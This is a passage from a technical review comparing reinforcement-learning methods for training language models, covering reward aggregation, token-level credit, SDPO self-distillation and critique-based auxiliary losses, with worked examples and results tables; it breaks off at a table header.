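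*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of dominance, in which a minor objective overrules the main one. Suppose seven of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, exceeds the length limit. In the table, correctness and length are normalised separately and weighted equally.

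| Answers | Correctness | Length | Sum | Priority-preserving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct, within the limit | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.76 | +0.47 |
| One correct, too long | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.27 | −0.28 |
| One wrong, within the limit | −2.65 | +0.38 | −2.27 | −2.56 |

The plain sum penalises the long correct answer exactly as much as the wrong one. The priority-preserving rule, called PAPO, still adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. If they conflict, it uses

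$$A = A_{\text{main}}\left(1 - \tanh\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{minor}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the minor objective. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the minor objective can shrink the main advantage almost to zero but can't reverse it. A final normalisation within the group keeps the correct answer above the wrong one. It doesn't keep the correct answer's advantage positive, though, and here training still makes that answer less likely.

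Unlike a gate, this rule preserves differences among answers that fail the main objective. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer correctly within 8,000 tokens and tested it on six sets of maths problems. Its average accuracy was 53.4% before training, 51.0% after training with GRPO, 50.9% with GDPO and 59.9% with PAPO. More than two fifths of PAPO's lead over GRPO comes from the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 21 of 30 problems with PAPO and 14 with GRPO. PAPO was also more accurate than GRPO on the other five sets, by about 6 percentage points on average.

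Equal scales would not guarantee equal influence either, because a judge can be more decisive about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge whose mark is a continuous number that rises with its confidence that an answer meets the criterion. A criterion's gain is the average mark of answers that truly meet it minus the average mark of those that don't. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for safety, and 0.6 and 0.4 for completeness, the gains are 0.8 and 0.2. Safety then counts four times as much as completeness, even with equal weights.

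Fan and colleagues used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, to rescale every criterion so that all gains were equal. This made the rewards worse, and with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.125 after division by 0.8, but 0.5 after division by 0.2.

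They had more success with clipping. For each group of answers, their method sorts the marks into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any mark outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one. This prevents one extreme mark from outweighing several moderate ones. Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. They also trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with three random seeds. Its score on WritingBench, which runs from 10 to 100, was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with the unclipped marks and 52.2 after training with the clipped ones.

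### More distinctions or more noise?

The repairs give the mould answers the following advantages. The separate-normalisation row omits the batch step. The priority row treats safety as the main objective and the sum of the other two marks as the minor one. Clipping would change nothing here because every mark is already 0 or 1.

| Rule | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
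| Accuracy and safety must hold together | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Safety as a gate | +0.90 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Completeness depends on accuracy | +0.99 | −0.77 | +0.99 | −1.21 |
| Separate normalisation | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.27 | −1.42 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Safety as the main objective | +0.90 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |

Every row contains a tie, though not always between the same answers. Each rule determines which differences between the answers affect the single number, and none of them keeps the three marks separate.

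Breaking a tie helps only if the difference between the answers is real and matters. Suppose a judge also rates style, and four equally stylish answers happen to get 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81. Normalising the style scores separately turns them into −1, +1, −1 and +1, as if two answers had succeeded and two had failed. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for ordinary GRPO. Other things being equal, the minimum squared error that noise causes in a prompt's normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

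But normalisation isn't always harmful. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the variance of a prompt's rewards indicates how sharply its gradient changes, so dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step size to each prompt. In experiments on GSM8K and MATH, this helped most in the middle of training. Early on, noisy gradients could hide the benefit.

*GDPO* provides evidence that producing more distinct advantages doesn't necessarily improve training. As the earlier count shows, GRPO without the standard deviation can produce more of them than ordinary GRPO. Yet the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the standard deviation never learned the required format for tool calls, scoring 0% on format compared with 76.3% for ordinary GRPO.

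Other researchers have found little advantage for GDPO over GRPO. In Hu and colleagues' programming tests, the two methods' average success rates differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. CorrGRPO beat both methods at every size, and its lead over GRPO was 0.8 to 4.2 points, without separating any answers that GRPO had tied. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GDPO was level with GRPO in mathematics and 0.9 points behind in tool use. Both teams were promoting their own methods and may have tuned GDPO less carefully.

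*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, is more negative. It reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a baseline that used a single gated reward. It attributes this to separate normalisation, which it says dilutes the signal about correctness, and recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers. These results are weak evidence against the method in general, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

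In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained with a single-group rubric lost little even though many of its answers tied. About two thirds of its groups of answers had identical rewards and so gave it no learning signal, but it matched the policy trained with a multi-group rubric on appropriateness. Its coverage was 1.5 points lower, which suggests that the multi-group rubric's extra distinctions helped the policy learn the details.

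Removing too many distinctions between marks can make the ranking much less accurate. When Fan and colleagues reduced each of Mistral-7B's marks to a yes or no, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% with the plain sum to 31.4%, largely because many answers tied. Clipping the marks instead raised the share by 1.9 points over the plain sum, because it removed only the largest differences and kept moderate ones. Using a better judge helped more than any of these rules. Replacing Mistral-7B with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the plain sum's share by 9.6 points, to 84.9%.

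## Does scoring every step or token remove the bottleneck?

Every rule for combining marks still gives the whole answer one number, so training raises or lowers the probability of a correct first paragraph and a wrong second one together. Other methods score parts of the answer separately. These range from only dividing up the ordinary reward to computing an advantage for every token the policy could have written at each position.

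### Learned critics

PPO's value function, also called a critic, predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Let $V_t$ be its prediction after the first $t$ tokens. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change it makes to the prediction:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

After the last token, the actual reward replaces the prediction. Suppose the mould answer X, which blames dry air, receives a reward of 0.5. The critic predicts 0.6 from the question alone, 0.7 after the first paragraph and 0.4 once the second paragraph mentions dry air. The first paragraph then gets +0.1, the claim about dry air −0.3 and the rest of the answer +0.1. These add up to −0.1, which is the reward minus the first prediction.

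The sum always works out this way, so a critic moves credit between tokens without adding any feedback. It can learn that "dry air" is a bad sign only from the rewards of earlier answers. An accurate critic speeds up learning but doesn't change the goal.

Without a critic, a developer can restart the policy from several points in an answer and compare how often the continuations succeed. Hübotter and colleagues point out that this needs many extra samples and still relies on the same scalar rewards.

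### Step-level reward models

A process reward model rates each step of a solution. For example, it could give high scores to the first two lines of a proof and a low score to the third, which contains the error. Researchers have trained such models for language-model reasoning since at least 2023.

Whether a model that scores every step or token adds feedback depends on where its training labels come from. A person who marks every step supplies information that a final pass or fail does not contain. But human labeling is expensive, so many developers label a step automatically by continuing from it many times and recording how often the final answer is right. This label estimates the same thing a critic predicts, the chance of success from that step, and contains no information that the final checker could not already provide.

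In recent comparisons, scoring each step or token has worked less well than scoring the whole answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs. With step-level rewards, 60.3% of the programs were correct on the first attempt, compared with 62.5% with one reward per answer. The model trained with step-level rewards was also slightly worse at summarising. They didn't test step-level rewards on general questions because the answers had no clear steps and labelling them would have taken six to eight times as many tokens. They were promoting a rival method, which may have biased the comparison, but Gernitis's small experiment also found lower accuracy with a reward for every token than with one for each answer.

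### From a critique to token rewards

Wang and colleagues' method, Text2Grad, starts by having GPT-4o reason about an answer, write a critique, and then list the phrases in the answer that the critique praises and those it faults. A Llama model learns to produce the critique and both lists, and serves as the judge during training.

Each token then gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 if it belongs to a good phrase, −1 if it belongs to a poor one and 0 otherwise. The basic update is

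$$\sum_t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Text2Grad passes these rewards through a critic, so a token also gets some credit or blame for the phrases that come after it. This matters when an early choice leads to a later mistake.

| Test | One reward per answer (PPO) | Phrase labels without a critique | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: overlap with a human summary, from 0 to 1 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
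| Programs: correct on the first attempt | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| General questions: AlpacaEval win rate | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

When GPT-4o labelled phrases without first explaining its judgement, the trained policy did worse on two of the three tests than a policy trained with one reward per answer. Labelling more tokens didn't help either. On the summaries, a version that labelled about 70% of the tokens, many of them function words such as "the", scored only 0.196. Whether finer credit helps or harms seems to depend on how accurately the judge places it.

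The trained judge's accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's labels, varied a great deal between tasks. GPT-4o agreed with 84% of the judge's "poor" labels on tokens in programs, but only 46% in answers to general questions. Random mistakes average out, but if the judge regularly faults a harmless phrase, the policy learns to avoid it.

The main comparisons also lack a version that sums the same phrase labels into one reward per answer. Some of the improvement over PPO may therefore come from a better-informed judge rather than from placing the rewards more precisely.

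### How much to change, but not what to write

A token reward leaves out a critique's advice on how to fix an error, as one of Wang and colleagues' examples shows. The policy had to write a function that joins two strings of brackets and tests whether the result is balanced. The critique pointed to the faulty lines and explained that the code should try the strings in both orders. Those lines received a reward of −1, but the advice about trying both orders did not enter the update.

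In the mould example, a reward of −1 on X's word "dry" would likewise raise the probability of both "cold" and "damp", although the critique supports only "damp".

More samples can often fix this. The policy will sometimes write "damp" and earn a positive reward, and in Wang and colleagues' example the trained policy did produce a correct function. But if the right word has a probability of one in 10,000, suppressing the wrong ones is a very slow way to find it. Song and colleagues object that rewards for stretches of text are still the same kind of signal as ordinary rewards, and their objection is strongest when the right word is this unlikely.

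### Rereading the answer with the feedback

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, gets the missing information from the model itself. It works in four steps:

1. The policy answers a question as usual.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message. If another sample in the group solved the problem, SDPO adds that solution.
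3. The software puts the question and the feedback into a new prompt, followed by a request to solve the question correctly. It then runs the model over the original answer and records which token the model would now predict at each position.
4. Training moves the policy's original predictions towards the new ones.

The model with the feedback in its prompt is called the teacher, and the model without it is the student. They are the same network, or nearly so. The teacher doesn't generate a new answer, so this step takes much less compute than drawing another sample.

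If $f$ is the feedback, the advantage of any possible next token $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if the feedback makes no difference. Hübotter and colleagues show that moving the student towards the teacher, as measured by the KL divergence, gives the update

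$$\sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, A_t(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

GRPO's update has only the first sum, over the tokens that the policy wrote. The second sum, over the vocabulary, adds the score vectors of tokens that the policy did not write, so the feedback can move the weights in directions that GRPO's score vectors do not supply.

Suppose the teacher reads the critique of X and then gives "dry" a probability of 0.1, "damp" 0.8 and "cold" 0.1. The last two columns show how much each method raises or lowers the raw value behind each probability.

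| Next word | Student | Teacher | SDPO advantage | Change with a reward of −1 on "dry" | Change with SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| damp | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | +0.20 | −0.01 |

Both methods push "dry" down by about the same amount, but SDPO gives nearly all of the gain to "damp". To save memory, SDPO computes separate advantages only for the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position and treats the rest as one group. With the top 100, each position gets 101 advantages, so a 300-token answer gets 30,300, whereas GRPO would give it one.

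SDPO can favour something that no sample contains. If a judge says that the answers should recommend an extractor fan, and one answer contains the words "you could install a", the teacher may predict "fan" as the next word. The update then raises the probability of that word. It can't teach the rest of the sentence, because the teacher only makes predictions along the answer that the policy wrote. The policy has to write "fan" in a later sample before it can get feedback on what follows.

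### What SDPO achieved

The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the samples. Training feedback came from a random half of each problem's tests, while the reported accuracy was based on all of them. The figures therefore measure performance on problems the model had practised, not on new ones.

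A second set of experiments, in science and tool use, did use separate test questions. The environment returned only a pass or a fail, so the teacher's extra information was a successful answer from the same group. Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. About two thirds of this difference comes from one of the ten model-subject combinations, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in chemistry, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models. SDPO's answers averaged about a third the length of GRPO's.

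SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt. Among Qwen3 models, SDPO's lead over GRPO was small at 0.6 billion parameters and grew with size. With an older Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A weak model can't use the error message to correct its answer, so its predictions as a teacher are little better than its predictions as a student.

Training can also become unstable, because the teacher changes whenever the student does. The next table compares ways of slowing the teacher down.

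| Teacher | Best accuracy on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| The student's current weights | 36.1% |
| The original weights, never updated | 48.8% |
| A running average that moves 1% towards the student at each step | 49.3% |
| Predictions that mix the original teacher with 1% of the current one | 50.6% |

Training eventually broke down when the teacher used the student's current weights. A frozen teacher did almost as well as a slowly updated one, so most of the benefit came from not updating the teacher quickly to match the student.

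Researchers disagree about whether SDPO protects what a model already knew. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, the average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that when models learned several tasks one after another, those trained with SDPO forgot more than those trained with GRPO and sometimes collapsed, partly because the teacher and student reinforced each other's formatting quirks. This loop has more time to build up over a series of tasks, which may explain the difference. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, calls the gradual narrowing of a model's reasoning paths the field's dominant failure.

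### Back to one number per answer

SDPO differs from GRPO in two ways. It uses richer feedback, and it assigns credit more finely. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two by running SDPO at three levels of detail on LiveCodeBench:

- The logit-level version, named after the raw values that a model turns into probabilities, gives an advantage to each of the 100 most likely tokens at every position.
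- The token-level version gives one only to the single most likely token at every position.
- The sequence-level version averages the advantages of the tokens in the answer and applies the result to the whole answer.

For an answer $y$ of length $|y|$, the sequence-level advantage is

$$A = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

This puts the bottleneck back, because the error message can now affect only the one number that multiplies the answer's score vector.

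The logit-level version did best, followed by the token-level version, the sequence-level version and GRPO. The sequence-level version beat GRPO by a clear margin, so a single number can convey part of what the feedback contributes if it is a better number than the one GRPO uses. It can't convey all of it, because the same feedback improved performance more when each token had its own advantage, and more still when the alternatives to each token also had their own.

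The sequence-level result is consistent with what better judges achieved using rubrics and partial credit. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no learning signal from eight programs that all fail, whereas SDPO can give them eight different advantages, depending on how much each error message changes the teacher's predictions. The change from token level to logit level is most relevant to the objection to Text2Grad, because both versions assign credit at every position, but only the logit-level version compares a range of words the policy could have written there.

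This is one experiment with one 8-billion-parameter model on one set of problems. It shows the order of the four methods, but the proportions could be quite different elsewhere, particularly in tasks where the judge's feedback is vague.

A related experiment varied the feedback but kept the fine-grained credit. It also measured how often the teacher solved the problems itself when asked to write an answer.

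| What the teacher's prompt added to the question | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct answer from the same group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's own attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Neither kind of feedback alone did much better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. A pass-or-fail checker is enough to identify a correct answer from the same group, so such an answer isn't really richer feedback. Adding the error messages to it raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points but barely changed the teacher's. A teacher's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well it teaches, much as a judge's ranking accuracy is to how good a policy it trains. Including the student's attempt made results worse because the teacher tended to repeat it.

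Fine-grained credit can also help when the judge returns only a pass or a fail. Hübotter (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, makes this point with the chemistry results. *Self-Distillation Zero* goes further and gives the teacher only the student's answer and the verdict on it. The model learns to revise an answer after being told whether it was right, then learns to predict the revised answer's tokens directly. This beat GRPO in mathematics and programming with two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters.

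The pass/fail verdict still supplies at most one bit. The rest of the information in the scores comes from the model, which may be able to identify a suspicious line when told that the program failed. An error message can carry many more bits about the task, and SDPO can use them.

### What the token advantages measure

A separate advantage for every token doesn't guarantee that the credit goes to the right ones. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, published in May 2026, work out what SDPO's advantages add up to. They assume that the model's predictions with and without the feedback are consistent with one underlying joint distribution. The advantages of the tokens in an answer then sum to

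$$\sum_t A_t(y_t) = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, y)}{P(f \mid x)},$$

which measures how much easier the feedback is to predict after reading the answer. If the feedback is "pass", and the model puts the chance of a pass at 20% from the question alone and at 80% after reading the answer, the advantages add up to $\log 4$, or 1.39. Each token's share is the change it makes to the predicted log-probability of a pass. In this case SDPO has built a critic without training a separate network.

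When the feedback is an error message, the formula, taken literally, rewards answers that make the error easier to predict. SDPO guards against this with a prompt that presents the message as a comment on an earlier attempt and asks for a correct solution. With this prompt, the consistency assumption can hold only roughly.

Even when the feedback is a correct solution, an answer can make that solution more predictable for reasons that have little to do with the question. In one example, a problem about binary strings, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. These words appear with good programs in general, so the advantage rewards them on every problem, and more samples would reinforce the policy's habit of using them.

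The proposed correction, CREDIT, checks whether a token would still look good if the question were different. It keeps the answer and the feedback, swaps in another question $x'$ from the same batch, and subtracts part of the teacher's new log-probability:

$$A_t(v) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x', f, y_{<t})$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$ and one substitute question for each answer, which requires one more pass through the model. In the example, CREDIT reinforced words specific to the problem, such as "swap" and "contiguous", and suppressed "median", which belonged to a wrong algorithm. CREDIT had the best overall results with both a Qwen and an Olmo model. It helped most where SDPO was weak and added little where SDPO already had a large lead over GRPO.

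*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* raises a more basic doubt about whether SDPO finds mistakes at all. For each failed program, the paper identifies the position where the teacher's and student's predictions differed most. In 45% to 71% of cases, that position was unrelated to the program's logic and often lay in a comment. The token there was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

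Changing that token still helped surprisingly often. When the researchers replaced it with the teacher's choice and let the student write the rest, 9.9% of the programs were correct. Letting the teacher write the rest raised this only to 13.3%. A different comment can lead to different code after it, so SDPO may work mainly by steering the rest of the answer. "Credit assignment" is therefore a misleading name for what the finest version does, because it improves the policy without reliably identifying what went wrong. These results don't undermine the ranking of the three versions of SDPO.

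### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO moves the student towards a teacher instead of maximising the judge's reward directly, so it relies on the teacher being better. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that even a much better teacher isn't enough.

They consider an idealised small step of size $\eta$, which changes the log-probabilities directly. If $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher, the step changes the student's average reward by approximately

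$$-\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(r,\; \log\frac{\pi_S}{\pi_T}\right),$$

where the covariance is over the student's own answers. The reward rises only if the answers that the student writes more often than the teacher tend to be bad ones. The teacher's average reward doesn't appear in the formula.

Their counterexample has three possible answers: one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The next table shows a simple case with a step size of 0.1.

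| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 70% | 14.4% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 2% | 50.4% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 28% | 35.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.400 | 0.710 | 0.396 |

The update makes the bad answer more common, even though the teacher is much better than the student and gives that answer slightly less often. The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the update sharply reduces its probability, and the lost probability goes to the other two answers. At first, the bad answer gains more than the excellent one because the student already gave it three times as often.

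If the teacher never changed, the decline would be brief. A second step would bring the average back to about 0.400, and further steps would bring it to the teacher's 0.710. In real training, the feedback differs for every sample and the teacher changes, so the student may spend much of its time in the early part of such a path. It is hard to tell from a three-answer example how often this happens in practice.

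The method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, DistIL, reverses the roles in the loss. At each position in the student's answer, it minimises

$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\, \log \pi_S(v),$$

so the teacher's probabilities decide how much each token counts. In the three-answer case, the first-order change in reward is then $\eta$ times the teacher's average reward minus the student's, which is positive whenever the teacher is better. The loss can also be estimated from words that the teacher writes, without access to its probabilities, so a person or an outside model could take the teacher's place.

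### Credit for choices that matter later

SDPO has a second weakness, which Text2Grad partly avoids. SDPO compares the teacher and student at one position at a time and doesn't account for how an early token affects the text that follows. Suppose X's second paragraph had begun with "Surprisingly," and this had made a false claim more likely. The teacher may give that word the same probability as the student does. Their predictions would then differ only later, at "dry", so SDPO would not penalize "Surprisingly".

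The full gradient of the distillation loss has another term that would deal with this. It multiplies each token's score vector by the total difference between teacher and student from that token onwards. This would make a token less likely if it leads to large differences later, even if it looks harmless by itself.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that leaving out this term can change the result of training. They construct a task with two steps and three possible actions. From the same starting policy, training converges to an average reward of 1/3 with only the local term and 2/5 with the full gradient. The updates are exact, so more samples would not close this gap.

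The policy in the proof has only two parameters. A policy flexible enough to match the teacher at every position would have no differences left, so the missing term would be zero. A language model has far more parameters, but it can't match the teacher perfectly either, because the teacher's input includes feedback that the student never gets. The problem could therefore also occur in large models, although its size is unknown.

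The experimental results are mixed. Hübotter and colleagues added the missing term to SDPO and found no measurable gain. DistIL, which includes future credit, generally beat SDPO in four scientific subjects and was also ahead in programming and mathematics. In biology, the SDPO model's chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right fell markedly after about 100 training steps, while the DistIL model's was more stable. But DistIL also changes the loss, so its lead doesn't show that future credit was responsible.

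### Combining the teacher with the reward

A teacher can point the wrong way, so some methods use the judge's reward to set the direction. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the reward determines whether the tokens of an answer become more or less likely, and the teacher determines only by how much. If X fails, every word of X becomes less likely, "dry" more so than the others. A mistaken teacher can then put the emphasis on the wrong words, but it can't make the words of a failed answer more likely. The drawback is that the method again adjusts only the words that the policy wrote, so it can't single out "damp" as the replacement.

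Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the GRPO and SDPO advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's. This clearly helped the smallest Qwen3 model, whose predictions as a teacher were unreliable. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average did slightly worse than SDPO alone. They acknowledge that SDPO's advantages, unlike GRPO's, are a biased guide to the expected reward. A larger sample reduces the noise in GRPO's estimate but not SDPO's bias, so the mixture makes most sense when the teacher is weak.

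Unlike SDPO, GRPO also adjusts its updates to the difficulty of a question. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) finds that the size of SDPO's advantages hardly varies with the pass rate $p$. It proposes multiplying the advantages by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the factor that GRPO's normalisation produces implicitly.

But if every sample in a group fails, the estimated pass rate is zero and so is this weight. The group again contributes nothing to the update, however informative its error messages are. This loses one of the clearest advantages of learning from words, which Hübotter and colleagues tested on problems that the policy almost never solved.

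The SDPO experiments used nine LiveCodeBench problems on which a set of 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B included a correct program less than 3% of the time. SDPO trained the model on one problem at a time, using the error messages from its failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a model that kept its earlier feedback in the prompt. One problem was solved only by SDPO, in one case after 321 attempts.

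Over all nine problems, SDPO needed about 20% fewer attempts than repeated sampling, but repeated sampling needed fewer on average for four of them. The comparison left out problems that no method solved. Still, the model improved at tasks for which it had never received a positive reward. For most problems in the wider test, which included ten somewhat easier ones, the teacher could not write a correct program at the start, even with the feedback in its prompt. Its token-by-token predictions nevertheless moved the student, over many updates, towards programs that neither could write at first.

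## Can feedback teach through a second loss beside the reward?

Self-distillation uses feedback to set better targets for an answer the policy has already written. A developer can also keep the reward update unchanged and add an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that uses the words of the feedback directly. In the simplest version, the model reads the question and its own answer and learns to predict the judge's critique, as it learned to predict text in pretraining.

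### A gradient from the critique's own words

If $c_i$ is the critique of sample $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss, the update becomes

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[A_i\, s_i + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid x, y_i)\Big].$$

The new term is the score vector of the critique, so the judge's words add an update direction that the answers didn't provide. The term also has no advantage factor, so the model still learns from a group in which every answer fails.

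In the mould example, training the model to predict the critique of X makes "damp" more likely after "mould comes from", but only in the setting where the model is writing a critique with X in its prompt. Its own answers about mould improve only if the two tasks share enough of the network. The loss also doesn't favour one answer over another. A model could predict perfectly that the judge will ask for an open window and still write Y, so the tie between W, X and Y remains.

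Some objectives called auxiliary only reweight the score vectors of steps that the policy took. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) turns critiques of an agent's steps into an extra term with the gradient $\sum_t u_t \nabla \log \pi_t$. The coefficient $u_t$ is positive for a step that the critique approves, negative for one that it faults and zero otherwise. The term therefore moves credit between steps without using the critique's words.

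Auxiliary losses are older than language-model agents. In 2016, Jaderberg and colleagues described UNREAL, a game-playing agent whose network also learned side tasks, such as predicting the next reward. These tasks gave the network something to learn from when rewards in the game were rare.

### Predicting the critique or learning from the revision

Song and colleagues tested two ways of using critiques. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a question, the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote a critique of up to 200 words, and the smaller model tried again with the critique in its prompt. The researchers wanted to improve the first attempt, because users usually can't supply a critique when they ask a question.

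Their first method, which they call feedback modelling, predicts the critique. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{critique}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \log \pi_\theta(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big],$$

where $h$ counts the attempts. Training maximises the total reward of the attempts minus $\lambda L_{\text{critique}}$, with $\lambda = 0.2$ in the experiments. The loss treats the answer as fixed text, so it doesn't push the policy towards answers whose critiques are easy to predict.

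The second method trains the first attempt on the revised answer. If $y_i$ is the first attempt and $y'_i$ the revision, it adds the update

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = R(x,y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x,y_j).$$

The model wrote $y'_i$ after reading the critique, but the update makes that answer more likely given the question alone. Each sample still has a single advantage, but the text it multiplies changes. If a judge says that the mould answers should recommend an extractor fan, the revisions will probably mention one. Training can then make the model more likely to recommend a fan in its first attempt, even though none of the original answers did. A revision of Y that adds the open window can also earn all three marks, which breaks the tie.

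Song and colleagues call this second method self-distillation too. Unlike SDPO, it trains on a new answer, so "revision training" is a clearer name here.

### Why the baseline comes from the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are correct. GRPO would normally subtract the revisions' average reward, which is 1, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the revisions. Subtracting the first attempts' average, 0.25, instead gives every revision an advantage of +0.75. Even if revisions succeeded only 95% of the time, all eight would be correct in 66% of groups, and those groups would give no signal under the usual baseline.

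The revisions also come from a different distribution than the first attempts, which complicates the policy gradient. An exact correction would multiply each revision's term by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x, y, c)},$$

the probability of the revision without the critique divided by its probability with it. On AIME problems, Song and colleagues found that the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities averaged about 142, which makes the correction far too extreme to use. They leave it out and accept some bias.

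Without the correction, a baseline no longer cancels out. Let $s'$ be the score vector of a revision given the question alone, $\bar r'$ the average reward of the revisions and $b$ the baseline. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \bar r')\, s'\big] + (\bar r' - b)\,\mathbb{E}[s'].$$

The first part favours good revisions over bad ones. The second part imitates revisions in general, and with the first-attempt baseline, its weight is how much the critique raised the average reward. If the revisions are also longer, the policy learns to write longer answers, and it learns this more reliably with more samples.

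The bias was worth accepting in their experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics. Versions that clipped the ratio were unstable. The usual baseline worked less well than the first-attempt baseline, as did simply imitating the correct revisions.

### Rare successes and few directions

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why predicting critiques might help. Learning from rare successes takes many samples because each sample has a low signal-to-noise ratio. They prove that, along any direction in the weights, this ratio is at most the square root of the pass rate, which is 0.1 when the pass rate is 1%.

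More samples can overcome the noise, but even the exact average gradient leaves a second problem. The few successful answers may resemble each other, so their score vectors may cover only a small set of directions. If the harder problems require changes elsewhere in the network, the reward update makes very slow progress on them until the policy starts producing different kinds of successful answers.

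A critique-prediction loss learns from failures too, and may therefore reach the directions that successes don't cover. Let $m$ and $C$ be the mean and covariance of the critique's score vector within those directions. In a simplified model with step size $\rho$, the expected squared distance that $T$ updates move the model's internal representation in them is

$$\rho^2\lambda^2\big(T\,\mathrm{tr}\,C + T^2\lVert m\rVert^2\big).$$

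The proof assumes that the answers still come from the untrained policy and that $m$ and $C$ are large enough in the neglected directions. It shows that the model moves, but Song and colleagues say explicitly that they don't prove the reward improves. The formula also doesn't require a critique to match its answer. If someone shuffled the critiques so that each answer had the wrong one, $m$ and $C$ would generally still be nonzero and the model would still move. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish useful lessons from any other sustained push on the same weights.

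### Large gains on puzzles, small gains in mathematics

The next table gives the quality of the first attempt after training. The first seven rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are a judge's scores from 1 to 10. The names in brackets are training sets.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Revision training | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
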